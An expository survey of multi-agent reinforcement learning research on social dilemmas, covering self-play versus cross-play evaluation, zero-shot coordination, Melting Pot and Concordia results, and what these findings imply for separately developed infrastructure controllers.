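# Separately developed infrastructure controllers and agents trained together in social-dilemma experiments

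## What it means for controllers to be trained together or apart

A controller is software that repeatedly observes a system and sets some quantity in it, such as the voltage at one point of a power grid, the length of a green light or the speed at which a computer sends data. Engineers can write the rule a controller follows by hand, or a program can learn it from experience. Two controllers interact whenever they act on the same system, and on grids, roads and data networks they mostly come from companies that never see each other's designs.

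Researchers studying conflict and cooperation between learning programs usually train the programs together, unlike separately developed infrastructure controllers, and then record how those same programs treat each other. Whether the programs end up sharing a resource peacefully or fighting over it, it is unclear whether the outcome would have been the same with a program from another laboratory.

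### Policies, rewards and games with several learners

Reinforcement learning methods improve a program's behaviour through trial and error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) separates the environment, a physical or virtual world whose state changes over time, from one or more agents, which receive information about that state and choose actions that influence it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward. For a pump controller, this might be the litres delivered minus the cost of the electricity. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones, through a discount factor γ just below 1.

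One common method, Q-learning, is simple enough to state in full. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate a small way towards what has just happened:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is the step size. With finitely many situations and actions and suitable step sizes, the estimates converge on the correct values, as Du, Leibo and colleagues explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). This guarantee applies to a single learner in an environment whose rules don't change.

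The guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is learning in the same environment. Several agents now act at the same time, their combined actions determine the environment's next state, and each agent receives its own reward. This is called a Markov game. The agents may all receive the same reward, as a team does, or their rewards may sum to zero, as in chess. Most real situations fall between these extremes and are called mixed-motive games. One example, from Du et al., is a football team whose players each receive a bonus for the goals they score personally. The players still want the team to win, but they can no longer rely on each other to pass.

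During joint training, the other agents are part of each agent's world, so as they learn, the same action in the same situation starts to produce different results. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this instability to continual co-adaptation, in which each agent adjusts to the others while they adjust to it. An agent's final policy therefore fits both the environment and the particular partners it trained with.

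### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. For two players who can each cooperate or defect, four payoffs describe it. R is what each gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

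1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which they label greed, or P > S, which they label fear. Both may hold.

The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell below, the first number goes to the player who picks the row.

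| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, all the conditions hold, and greed and fear are both present. Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

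Other dilemmas lack one of the two motives. The Stag Hunt has fear but no greed. A player who was sure the partner would cooperate would have no reason to defect, so the choice depends on what each player expects of the other. Albrecht and colleagues explain why learning agents often miss the good outcome. Early in training, the agents act more or less at random, so an agent that cooperates often meets an uncooperative partner and earns nothing. The agents then come to favour the safe action before they can learn that cooperating together earns more.

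Outside textbook matrix games, a controller usually cooperates, or fails to, over thousands of small adjustments rather than in a single choice. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the same four conditions to the long-run payoffs of whole policies, which allowed them to study dilemmas in small simulated worlds where agents gather apples or hunt prey.

### Self-play, independent learners, populations and separate development

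*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent practises against copies or past versions of itself. Programs for chess, Go and poker became superhuman this way. Writers on cooperation use the word more loosely, for any training in which all the agents learn together within one run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that self-play suits two-player games of pure conflict because all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. A perfect chess program would therefore do as well against a perfect opponent it had never met as against a copy of itself, but team games carry no such guarantee.

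Independent learners each run their own learning rule on their own data. In the simplest version, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, every agent applies Q-learning separately and treats the others as part of the environment. In the pseudocode for this method in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), all the agents act at the same time step in the same world, and then each updates its own estimates from its own reward. The other agents' actions therefore affect every entry in an agent's data, even if it has no access to their rewards or methods. Independent learners are co-trained in the sense that their policies take shape while they interact with one another. When a paper reports that "independent" agents learned to fight or to share, the word describes the learning rule and does not show that the agents were trained apart.

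Training in a population exposes an agent to a wider range of partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Researchers train several pairs of agents from different random starts and save copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, so that the collection holds partners of varied skill. They then train one more agent to do well with the whole collection. Ni and colleagues warn that this agent tends to settle on a generalist policy that does passably with every partner without adapting to any of them. The agent has also met only the kinds of partners that the laboratory's own training produced.

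The remaining arrangement, separate development, is the usual one in infrastructure. Different parties design or train their controllers without access to each other's, and they may use different algorithms and simulators, or no learning at all. Experiments on mixed-motive games have seldom used this arrangement. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) notes that earlier studies of negotiation between learning agents had not paired independently trained ones.

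### Self-play and cross-play scores

The cost of meeting a stranger is measurable. Let one training run of an algorithm A produce a pair of policies (π₁, π₂), one for each role, and let J(π₁, π₂) be the total reward that the pair can expect to earn. Runs differ because training involves chance, which researchers control through a starting number, the random seed. Following the notation of Ni and colleagues, the scores are averages over training runs:

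self-play score of A = E[ J(π₁, π₂) ]

cross-play score of A = E[ ½ J(π₁, ρ₂) + ½ J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

The pair (ρ₁, ρ₂) comes from a separate run of A, and E is the expectation over runs. If (ρ₁, ρ₂) comes instead from a run of a different algorithm B, the second formula gives the cross-play score between A and B.

A laboratory might train eight runs and test every first-role policy with every second-role policy, recording the results in an eight-by-eight table. The diagonal holds the self-play results, where both policies come from the same run, and the other 56 cells hold the cross-play results. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) take a small gap between the two averages to mean that agents coordinate as well with partners from other runs as with their own training partners, and a large gap to mean that they rely on arbitrary conventions from training.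 A convention here is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it helps only if the other agents follow it too.

These formulas assume that both agents earn the same reward. If each agent has its own reward, each needs a separate score, because the total can stay the same while one agent gains at the other's expense.

### Two pumps on one supply

A small invented example illustrates the gap. Two pumps, each with its own controller, share a supply pipe that can serve only one of them at a time. The north pump can draw in the morning and the south pump in the afternoon, or the other way round, and both schedules are equally good. The controllers receive a reward of 10 on days when the pumps' hours fit together and 0 on days when they clash. They start training together with no bias toward either schedule. They find one by chance, and the reward reinforces it until it sticks. Half of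 all training runs end with one schedule and half with the other.

Two controllers from the same run always have compatible schedules, so the self-play score is 10. If an operator installs the north controller from one run and the south controller from another, the chance that the two runs settled on the same schedule is one half, so the cross-play score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Treutlein and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which robots learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right, but crash half the time when they meet robots from another training run.

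Some pairs of pumps earn 10 a day and the rest earn nothing, so an operator who buys a single pair never earns 5. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play results also clustered around several separate values, and they warn that a handful of runs can easily miss some of them.

The gap also depends on how evenly the runs happen to split between the two schedules. If a fraction p of runs settles on the first schedule, the cross-play score is 10 × (p² + (1 − p)²), which is 5 at p = 0.5, 8.2 at p = 0.9 and 10 at p = 1. Anything that nudges all developers towards the same schedule, even a default setting in a popular simulator, will narrow the gap without making any controller more capable.

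Two agents that have each learned to defect every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma above get 1 each when they play together. If an unconditional defector from another run replaces one of them, both players still get 1. The self-play and cross-play scores are equal, and both are poor. A gap of zero therefore means only that the outcome does not depend on who trained with whom, not that the outcome is good.

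A policy that ignores its partner behaves the same way with strangers, but that behaviour may not work as well with them. A defector defects with any partner, and defection does not need a particular response from the partner to work. The pump controllers also ignore each other, since each keeps its own hours, but they fail half the time with strangers because those hours work only if the other pump keeps the complementary ones.

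The dependence is even stronger when a policy relies on the partner's replies. For example, agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma for many rounds might learn to cooperate only after a certain opening sequence of moves. If every training run produces a different sequence, each agent will earn close to 3 a round with its training partner and about 1 a round with an agent from another run. Ni and colleagues explain that, in general, training optimises an agent for the situations that it and its partner create together, so there is no guarantee that it will perform well in the different situations that arise with a new partner.

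In gridworld experiments, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) found that independent learners lost between 34% and 72% of their reward in a game of laser tag when paired with partners from other training runs. They lost only 0.3% in a version where they collected apples and had no need to coordinate. A forecast of conflict should therefore hold for separately developed controllers more often than a forecast of cooperation, because mutual defection, unlike most kinds of cooperation, requires no understanding between the parties.

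### How much of a stranger is a second training run?

Cross-play within one algorithm pairs agents that differ only in their random seed, while controllers from two rival manufacturers differ by far more. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) objects that agents from the same algorithm share an architecture, so the agent being tested may retain implicit knowledge of partners that are supposed to be strangers. It therefore pairs that agent with 40 others from four ordinary self-play methods, none of which aims at coordination with strangers. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) also reports cross-play within an algorithm and between algorithms separately.

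Wolski and colleagues tested an intermediate case, eleven versions of a single algorithm that differed in details of the code, and found no meaningful extra loss (an average of 4.85 between versions against 4.89 within them). This is mildly reassuring for researchers who have the resources for only the less demanding test. It offers a network operator little reassurance, because one team produced all the versions and deliberately varied a known list of settings in one game. In all these tests, the two agents also pursue the same reward, which may well not be true of rival firms' products.

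### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research problems deal directly with agents that have not trained together. One is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must coordinate with a partner from a separate training run without any practice together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask what learning rule several designers should agree to use if their agents must later interact without coordinating beforehand. Their example is automated vehicles from multiple firms. The designers can agree on the rule, but each implements it alone, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) specifies that they cannot agree on random seeds. Treutlein and colleagues also rule out sharing parameters or code. The agents' policies stay fixed once they meet.

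Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can work with teammates it did not choose and was not designed with. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions: there is no prior coordination, the agent has no control over its teammates' policies, and the teammates are collaborative, meaning that any private aims they have do not conflict with the common task. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) repeats these assumptions almost unchanged. In a pick-up football match among strangers, for example, a newcomer can watch who is fast and play to that, but cannot change anyone else's habits.

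Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork differ in how much of the situation the designer may choose. In zero-shot coordination, the designer recommends a rule to all parties at once, while in ad hoc teamwork, the designer builds a single player and takes the others as given, often letting that player learn about them during the game. In a puzzle from Hu and colleagues, in the form that Treutlein and colleagues use, two players must each pull one of ten unlabelled levers. They get a reward only if they pull the same one, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If both players follow a rule designed for strangers, they should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that two strangers can both single out. But if the teammates are ordinary self-play agents, each of which has settled on some lever with a reward of 1, choosing the 0.9 lever earns nothing, and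 the best a newcomer can do without further information is to guess among the other nine.

Researchers do not fully agree on how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues treat the two as related but separate problems, because a zero-shot agent only has to work with partners that have also been prepared to work with strangers. The second view is more useful for controllers in the field, since it draws attention to what the other manufacturer was trying to do. Both views apply only where the parties broadly want the same thing, which excludes a good deal of infrastructure.

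### Four questions for every case

A controller can be developed alone or with copies of itself, a fixed set of partners, or a population of partners. This is also true of controllers with hand-written rules. An engineer who tunes a product on a test bench full of the same company's products has, in effect, fitted it to work with those products.

Developers can share an algorithm, an objective or a standard, and these differ in how well they prevent clashes. The pump controllers come from the same algorithm and serve the same objective, yet half the mixed pairs clash. One line in a published standard, giving the morning to the north pump, would have prevented every clash. But a standard may not cover the point on which two products conflict, so it matters what the document includes.

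Adapting after deployment helps a mismatched pair of controllers only if their ways of adapting are compatible, which the developers may never have checked. Suppose that after every clash each pump controller flips a coin to decide whether to switch between morning and afternoon, and that both stop switching once their hours fit. After any clash there is an even chance that exactly one of them switches, which ends the problem. A mismatched pair will therefore clash for two days on average and then earn 10 a day permanently. Treutlein and colleagues describe an older algorithm by Craig Boutilier that works on this principle, with agents choosing randomly among equally good actions until they happen to coordinate. But if both controllers always switch after a clash, they move together between morning and afternoon and clash every day. When the parties have opposed interests, a controller that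 keeps learning from its own reward can also learn to exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally.

The effect of training controllers together or apart also depends on whether the parties' interests conflict. In the pump example as described, they don't, and a clash benefits neither owner. Suppose instead that morning water is more valuable, so that a matched day is worth 7 to the owner whose pump runs in the morning and 3 to the other. Both owners still prefer either schedule to a clash, but each prefers a different schedule. This is a bargaining problem, a game with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently, and each side has some reason to hold out. The conflict is greater in a social dilemma, where each party gains by defecting even if it fully understands its partner. The outcome may also affect people outside the game. Two pricing programs that learn to keep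 prices high are cooperating if only the two sellers are considered, but their customers are better off if that cooperation breaks down when one program meets an unfamiliar rival.

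## Gridworld dilemmas with familiar and unfamiliar players

Gridworlds are simple computer games in which players move between squares on a flat map. For their 2017 paper on social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues built the gridworlds Gathering and Wolfpack and trained agents together in them. Four years later, researchers at DeepMind released Melting Pot, a set of tests that places trained agents among players they have not encountered before.

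### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Each apple regrows a fixed time after it is taken. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice is "tagged" and removed from the game for a set number of steps. Tagging earns no points, so the only reason to tag the other player is to have all the apples for a while.

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the squares the agent can see and estimates the value Q of each of its eight possible actions. The networks were small, with two layers of 32 units. The agents began by moving at random and gradually shifted to the actions with the highest estimates. They learned independently but shared one world throughout the 40 million steps of training.

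Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game, and measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. Agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or removal was long, and less when apples were plentiful and removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose. When apples grew back very fast, one player could not pick them all, so it gained nothing by removing the other.

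In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the qualifying distance was wider. They learned to do this either by meeting first and setting off together, or by having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other before closing in.

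A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to tag that player it has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires each wolf to respond to where the other is. The larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A payoff table would not have been enough to predict this, since both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

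Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience also defected less in both games. A larger store holds more of the partner's behaviour, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helped agents to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate the hunt in Wolfpack. If so, some of the cooperation in these games came from skill at handling one particular partner, and training never paired the agents with anyone else.

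Agents also learn to aim by practising on a particular target. Even if conflict carries over to strangers more readily than cooperation does, an aggressive agent may well keep firing at a stranger but with worse aim, which would fit the losses that Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag.

### The payoff matrix already contains some cross-play

To show that Gathering and Wolfpack were social dilemmas at all, Leibo and colleagues needed values for R, P, S and T, the payoffs for the four combinations of cooperating and defecting. A gridworld has no such numbers written into its rules, so they estimated them by experiment and called the result an empirical payoff matrix. For Gathering, the procedure ran as follows:

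1. Agents trained with plentiful apples and short removal times served as the cooperators. Agents trained with scarce apples and long removal times served as the defectors.
2. The researchers drew a cooperator and a defector at random for each side.
3. They matched these policies against each other for an episode of 1,000 steps and entered each player's reward in the corresponding cell of the matrix.
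4. They repeated the draw until the averages settled, and did all this separately for each combination of apple regrowth and removal time.

When the results met the conditions for a social dilemma, the game was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed was present because an aggressor facing a peaceful player could take all the apples. Fear was present because a peaceful player facing an aggressor never had time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressors tended to tag each other in turn, so each had some. The same procedure in Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

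The matching step means that the 2017 paper already contains a limited form of cross-play. Cooperators and defectors came from different training conditions, so every value of S and T in the matrix comes from a game between agents that had not trained together. Where the matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, the aggressor profited from a peaceful opponent it had never met, which is evidence that exploitation does not require familiarity.

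The matrix does not show how much either player lost by playing with an unfamiliar partner, because that requires comparing the results with those of pairs that had trained together. It also averages over many draws, which can hide failures. For example, if one Wolfpack cooperator looks for its partner first while another goes straight to the prey and waits, they might hunt badly together, but R could still be high because most other pairs did well.

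Cooperators trained with plentiful apples also had to play in versions of the game where apples were scarce, so their surroundings changed along with their opponent. Every agent came from the same laboratory and used the same learning algorithm. The matrix describes the incentives facing two kinds of policy, but it does not show whether another developer's agent would belong to either kind.

### How Melting Pot introduces strangers

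Melting Pot is designed to test how agents behave with unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) motivates this with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles or will come to dominate the road, and they need to drive well in both cases.

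The substrate is the physical part of a game, meaning its map, objects and rules. The agents under test, called the focal population, train together in the substrate for as long as their developers like. The testers train a separate background population, which the focal agents never meet during training. The substrate and the background population make up a scenario, which developers may use only for testing. During a scenario, an agent can react to what it observes, but its policy is no longer trained.

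If a scenario has m focal players with rewards R₁ to Rₘ, the score is their average:

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

The background players' rewards do not count. In resident mode, a few strangers join a majority of focal players, while in visitor mode the focal players are the minority. A universalization test fills every place with copies of a single focal agent, which exposes agents that do well only because others in their population behave differently.

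The testers chose how the unfamiliar players in Melting Pot behave. To make a player that always defects, for instance, they rewarded it for collecting the tokens that stand for defection, then checked that it did. They also used short scripts to combine learned behaviours, for example to make a player that cleans a river only while others are cleaning. These players are useful extremes, but a rival manufacturer's controller is built to do a job rather than to test somebody else's product, so it may behave less consistently than any of them.

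The first edition had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tried three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, and trained a selfish and a prosocial version of each, except in games of pure conflict. Each selfish agent maximised its own reward, while prosocial agents pooled their rewards during training so that each maximised the group's average.

### Selfish and prosocial agents in unfamiliar company

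Four of the games show how differently the two kinds of training can turn out. In the open version of Commons Harvest, 16 players pick apples from patches that never recover once someone takes the last apple. In Clean Up, seven players eat apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. The other two are eight-player versions of the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players gather tokens that stand for one of two choices. When two players interact, their tokens determine the payoffs.

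The table gives the average reward per focal player for agents trained with V-MPO, as Leibo and colleagues report it.

| Game | Company | Selfish training | Prosocial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | Own population | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | 14 agents with 2 aggressive strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| | 10 agents with 6 aggressive strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| **Clean Up** | Own population | 0.0 | 188.6 |
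| | 3 agents with 4 strangers who clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| | 4 agents with 3 strangers who never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| **Stag Hunt** | Own population | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| | 1 agent with 7 stag hunters | 29.8 | 18.1 |
| | 1 agent with 7 hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Own population | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| | 1 agent with 7 cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| | 6 agents with 2 defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |

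In Commons Harvest, the prosocial agents earned four times as much as the selfish ones when each group played among itself. With two aggressive strangers among the 16 players, the prosocial agents lost more than 60% of that reward, and with six strangers they earned less than the selfish ones. The selfish agents earned about 16 whoever they played with, a stable but poor result, like that of two unconditional defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that moved at random earned 30.0 among themselves, nearly twice as much, presumably because they seldom stripped a patch bare.

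Clean Up shows that forecasts of conflict don't always hold when agents play with strangers. The selfish agents earned nothing among themselves, so an observer who had seen only their training would have predicted disaster. Yet they earned 280.5 each when they joined four strangers who kept the river clean, because they could benefit from the cleaning while remaining selfish. Prosocial training helped in all three settings. Even with three free riders among seven players, the prosocial agents earned something where the selfish ones earned nothing.

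The prosocial agents in Clean Up did poorly when they played with copies of themselves. Seven copies of one agent earned an average reward of 13.5, compared with 188.6 for the mixed population they came from. This seems to be because the agents in the mixed population had divided the work, and a single policy could not fill every role. For an operator, this would mean that many copies of one successful controller can fail together even when no competitor's product is involved.

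In the Stag Hunt, selfish and prosocial agents did about equally well with their training partners. With hare hunters, the prosocial agent earned 3.7 and the selfish one 20.8, a difference that could not have been predicted from their training scores. Leibo and colleagues attribute results of this kind to overfitting, meaning that agents fit their training situation so closely that they fail outside it. Prosocial agents had trained only with cooperators, so they had never learned how to respond to a defector.

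This explanation does not cover everything in the table. A prosocial agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned only 6.0 among seven strangers who cooperated unconditionally, a third of what it earned with familiar players. The selfish agent earned 21.3 among the same kind of strangers. Exploiting a cooperator normally earns 4 points and cooperating with one earns 3, a difference too small to explain the gap, so the prosocial agent probably took part in fewer interactions. When agents share their rewards, each is also rewarded for what the others do, and some never learn to do their part. Leibo and colleagues mention this "lazy agent" problem in general but do not apply it to this result. If it is the cause here, the prosocial agent was a weak player, which was evident from its score among strangers but not from its score with familiar players.

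Selfish training did not guarantee robustness either. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards for the walls they claim. Selfish A3C agents played peacefully with one another and earned 236.3 each. One scenario tests whether agents that have learned to divide territory fairly can still defend it, by placing one of them among eight aggressive strangers. The selfish A3C agent evidently defended its territory badly, earning 27.3, while an agent trained specifically for the scenario earned 273.4.

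The closed version of Commons Harvest showed the opposite pattern. Its apples grow in rooms with a single entrance, which one player can guard. Selfish V-MPO agents earned 99.4 with the agents they trained with and still earned 81.2 when four of them joined twelve aggressive, unfamiliar players, whereas prosocial agents' scores fell from 26.1 to 4.7. An agent that controls its own room depends much less on how other players behave, so it matters less who trained them.

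Selfish OPRE agents also failed in a way unrelated to aggression, by not following a local custom when they would have gained from it. This happened in Bach or Stravinsky, a bargaining problem over which of two choices to share. The agents earned 10.4 with one another and 8.9 as visitors to a population that always chose Bach, but 1.3 among strangers who always chose Stravinsky. An agent trained for the Stravinsky scenario earned 6.5.

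These numbers come from one training run per game and algorithm version, so another run might have produced different behavior. The rows of the table also differ in the number of focal players and in how much there was to gain, so comparing the two columns within a row is safer than comparing rows.

A low score for the agents under test does not always mean a worse outcome overall. Leibo and colleagues measured what the background players earned in scenarios where the agents under test were not the majority. The background players usually did better alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. When a generous agent does badly among exploiters, some of what it loses goes to them. A buyer who looks only at the product's own score would miss this.

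### What changed after the first edition

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the set to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and ran each training method three times. They warn that without such tests, researchers can mistake agents' growing adaptation to one another for progress. In one group of kitchen scenarios, an agent acting at random outperformed every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers, while the trained agents interfered with them.

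The new results also changed some of the old conclusions. V-MPO had scored best on average in 2021, but a revised version of A3C overtook it. Agapiou and colleagues think this is most likely because of an added component that keeps rewards on a common scale. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones on average, but they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where they had seemed fragile the year before. The scenarios and algorithms had both changed, so the new results do not refute the earlier measurements, but they do make those measurements a poor basis for a general rule about prosocial training.

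A contest based on Melting Pot then drew 23 teams, whose entries faced 51 scenarios that they had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked whether the winners were actually good at cooperating. They used labels that recorded which social abilities each scenario called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Their model predicts an entry's score as a product of seven factors, one for each ability:

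predicted score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

If the scenario requires ability j, the factor fⱼ is θⱼ, the entry's estimated chance of having that ability. Otherwise, fⱼ is ρ, a single number measuring how well the entry does when nobody needs to cooperate. Higher-scoring entries had a much higher ρ, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The contest winner used hand-written rules tailored to each game. A high score among strangers can therefore come from general competence in situations that require little cooperation. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were sparse. For several entries, the model's predictions were too poor to be useful.

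More recent work tries to prepare agents for strangers during training. In *Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), some agents in each round switch to stand-in policies. At some stages of training these stand-ins imitate the agents' own earlier behaviour, and at others an update pushes them away from it, so they come to prefer different actions in the same situations. Feng, Lin and colleagues include the second kind of update because past versions of an agent tend to share its habits. If every agent in a game of Chicken has learned to give way, practising with old copies will not prepare any of them for a stranger who refuses to.

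Feng and colleagues tested six methods, including their own, with Melting Pot's unfamiliar players in five games, and their method did best in 22 of 25 scenarios. Another method, which stores and reuses past policies, beat ordinary joint training in all five scenarios of a pure coordination game but lost to it in all five scenarios of Chicken. More varied practice therefore does not always help, and the kind of variety seems to matter. The scores are relative, with 1 for the best of the six methods and 0 for the worst, so the top score does not mean a method did well in absolute terms. Agapiou and colleagues had already found this problem in a coin-collecting game, where rescaled scores were high although no agent had learned to cooperate.

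Others have reported gains from related ideas. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), Wang, Jin and colleagues let an agent adjust its policy by looking up stored examples of how teammates and opponents behave. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that training with a mixed pool of partners led agents to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In all of this work, a single laboratory still chooses the kinds of partner the agent trains with.

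### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest ran the same kind of test in text instead of gridworlds. Concordia is a simulation program in which agents describe what they want to do and a game master determines what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, to which 25 teams submitted agents. In one setting, fruit merchants haggle over prices. In another, workers decide whether to join a strike that will succeed only if enough of them take part.

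Every team used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory, calculations and prompt wording. The teams practised on published scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar co-players, including other teams' leading agents. These agents came closer to separate development than any in the gridworld studies, because different people built them without designing them for one another.

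The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than the baseline, which the organisers called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging bad behaviour in others.

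Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues say this may mean the teams had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios, in which case the low average would not reflect a fundamental limit of language models. Gemma 2 was also a small model, chosen partly for its cost, and it sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the score of 0.426 does not indicate how well current agents cooperate.

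The shared model also limits what the contest can show about strangers. Two agents built on Gemma 2 are likely to interpret a situation in similar ways, which might help them agree or lead them to make the same mistakes. The agents could also talk to each other, while two pump controllers with incompatible schedules can't resolve a misunderstanding that way unless someone has designed a way for them to communicate.

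### Describing how agents learn or predicting what machines will do

Someone could reply that none of this counts against the 2017 experiments, because they were never meant to forecast how particular machines would behave. Leibo and colleagues say as much. They take what they call a descriptive view, and ask which social effects emerge when each agent uses a given learning rule. On this view, it is no defect that each agent's world keeps changing as the other learns, since real learners face the same thing. They also limit the comparison with people and animals to habitual behaviour.

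This is a good defence of the experiments. The effect of scarcity on aggression and the opposite effects of network size in the two games are findings about a learning process, and testing the agents with unfamiliar players would not make them false. A similar debate concerns the use of language-model agents to simulate societies. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that agents with interests of their own can produce social mechanisms, but that these will not be human ones.

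However, this defence limits where the findings apply. They hold only if every agent uses the learning rule in question and learns alongside the others, and two controllers from different manufacturers usually meet neither condition. It would be inconsistent to defend Gathering as a description of co-trained learners and then cite it as evidence that rival firms' controllers will fight when supplies run short. Leibo and colleagues come close to doing this when they suggest that such models could inform policy on real social dilemmas. That suggestion would need evidence that the real parties learn in a similar way and learn together.

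The incentives in these experiments carry over to infrastructure controllers more easily than the behaviour does. If a shortage makes it profitable for a controller to shut out a competitor, that is true no matter who built the two controllers. Whether the controller learns this, and whether it can shut out a competitor it has never trained against, depends on how its developers designed and trained it.

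## Partners who share a goal but never trained together

A Melting Pot agent that scores badly among strangers may have met players who exploited it, players who misunderstood it, or both. In the card game Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked, all players receive one common score, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. If two skilled agents do badly together in these games, the likely cause is a clash of habits. But an agent that coordinates well with strangers in Hanabi has had nothing to gain by cheating them, so its results do not show how it would behave in a social dilemma.

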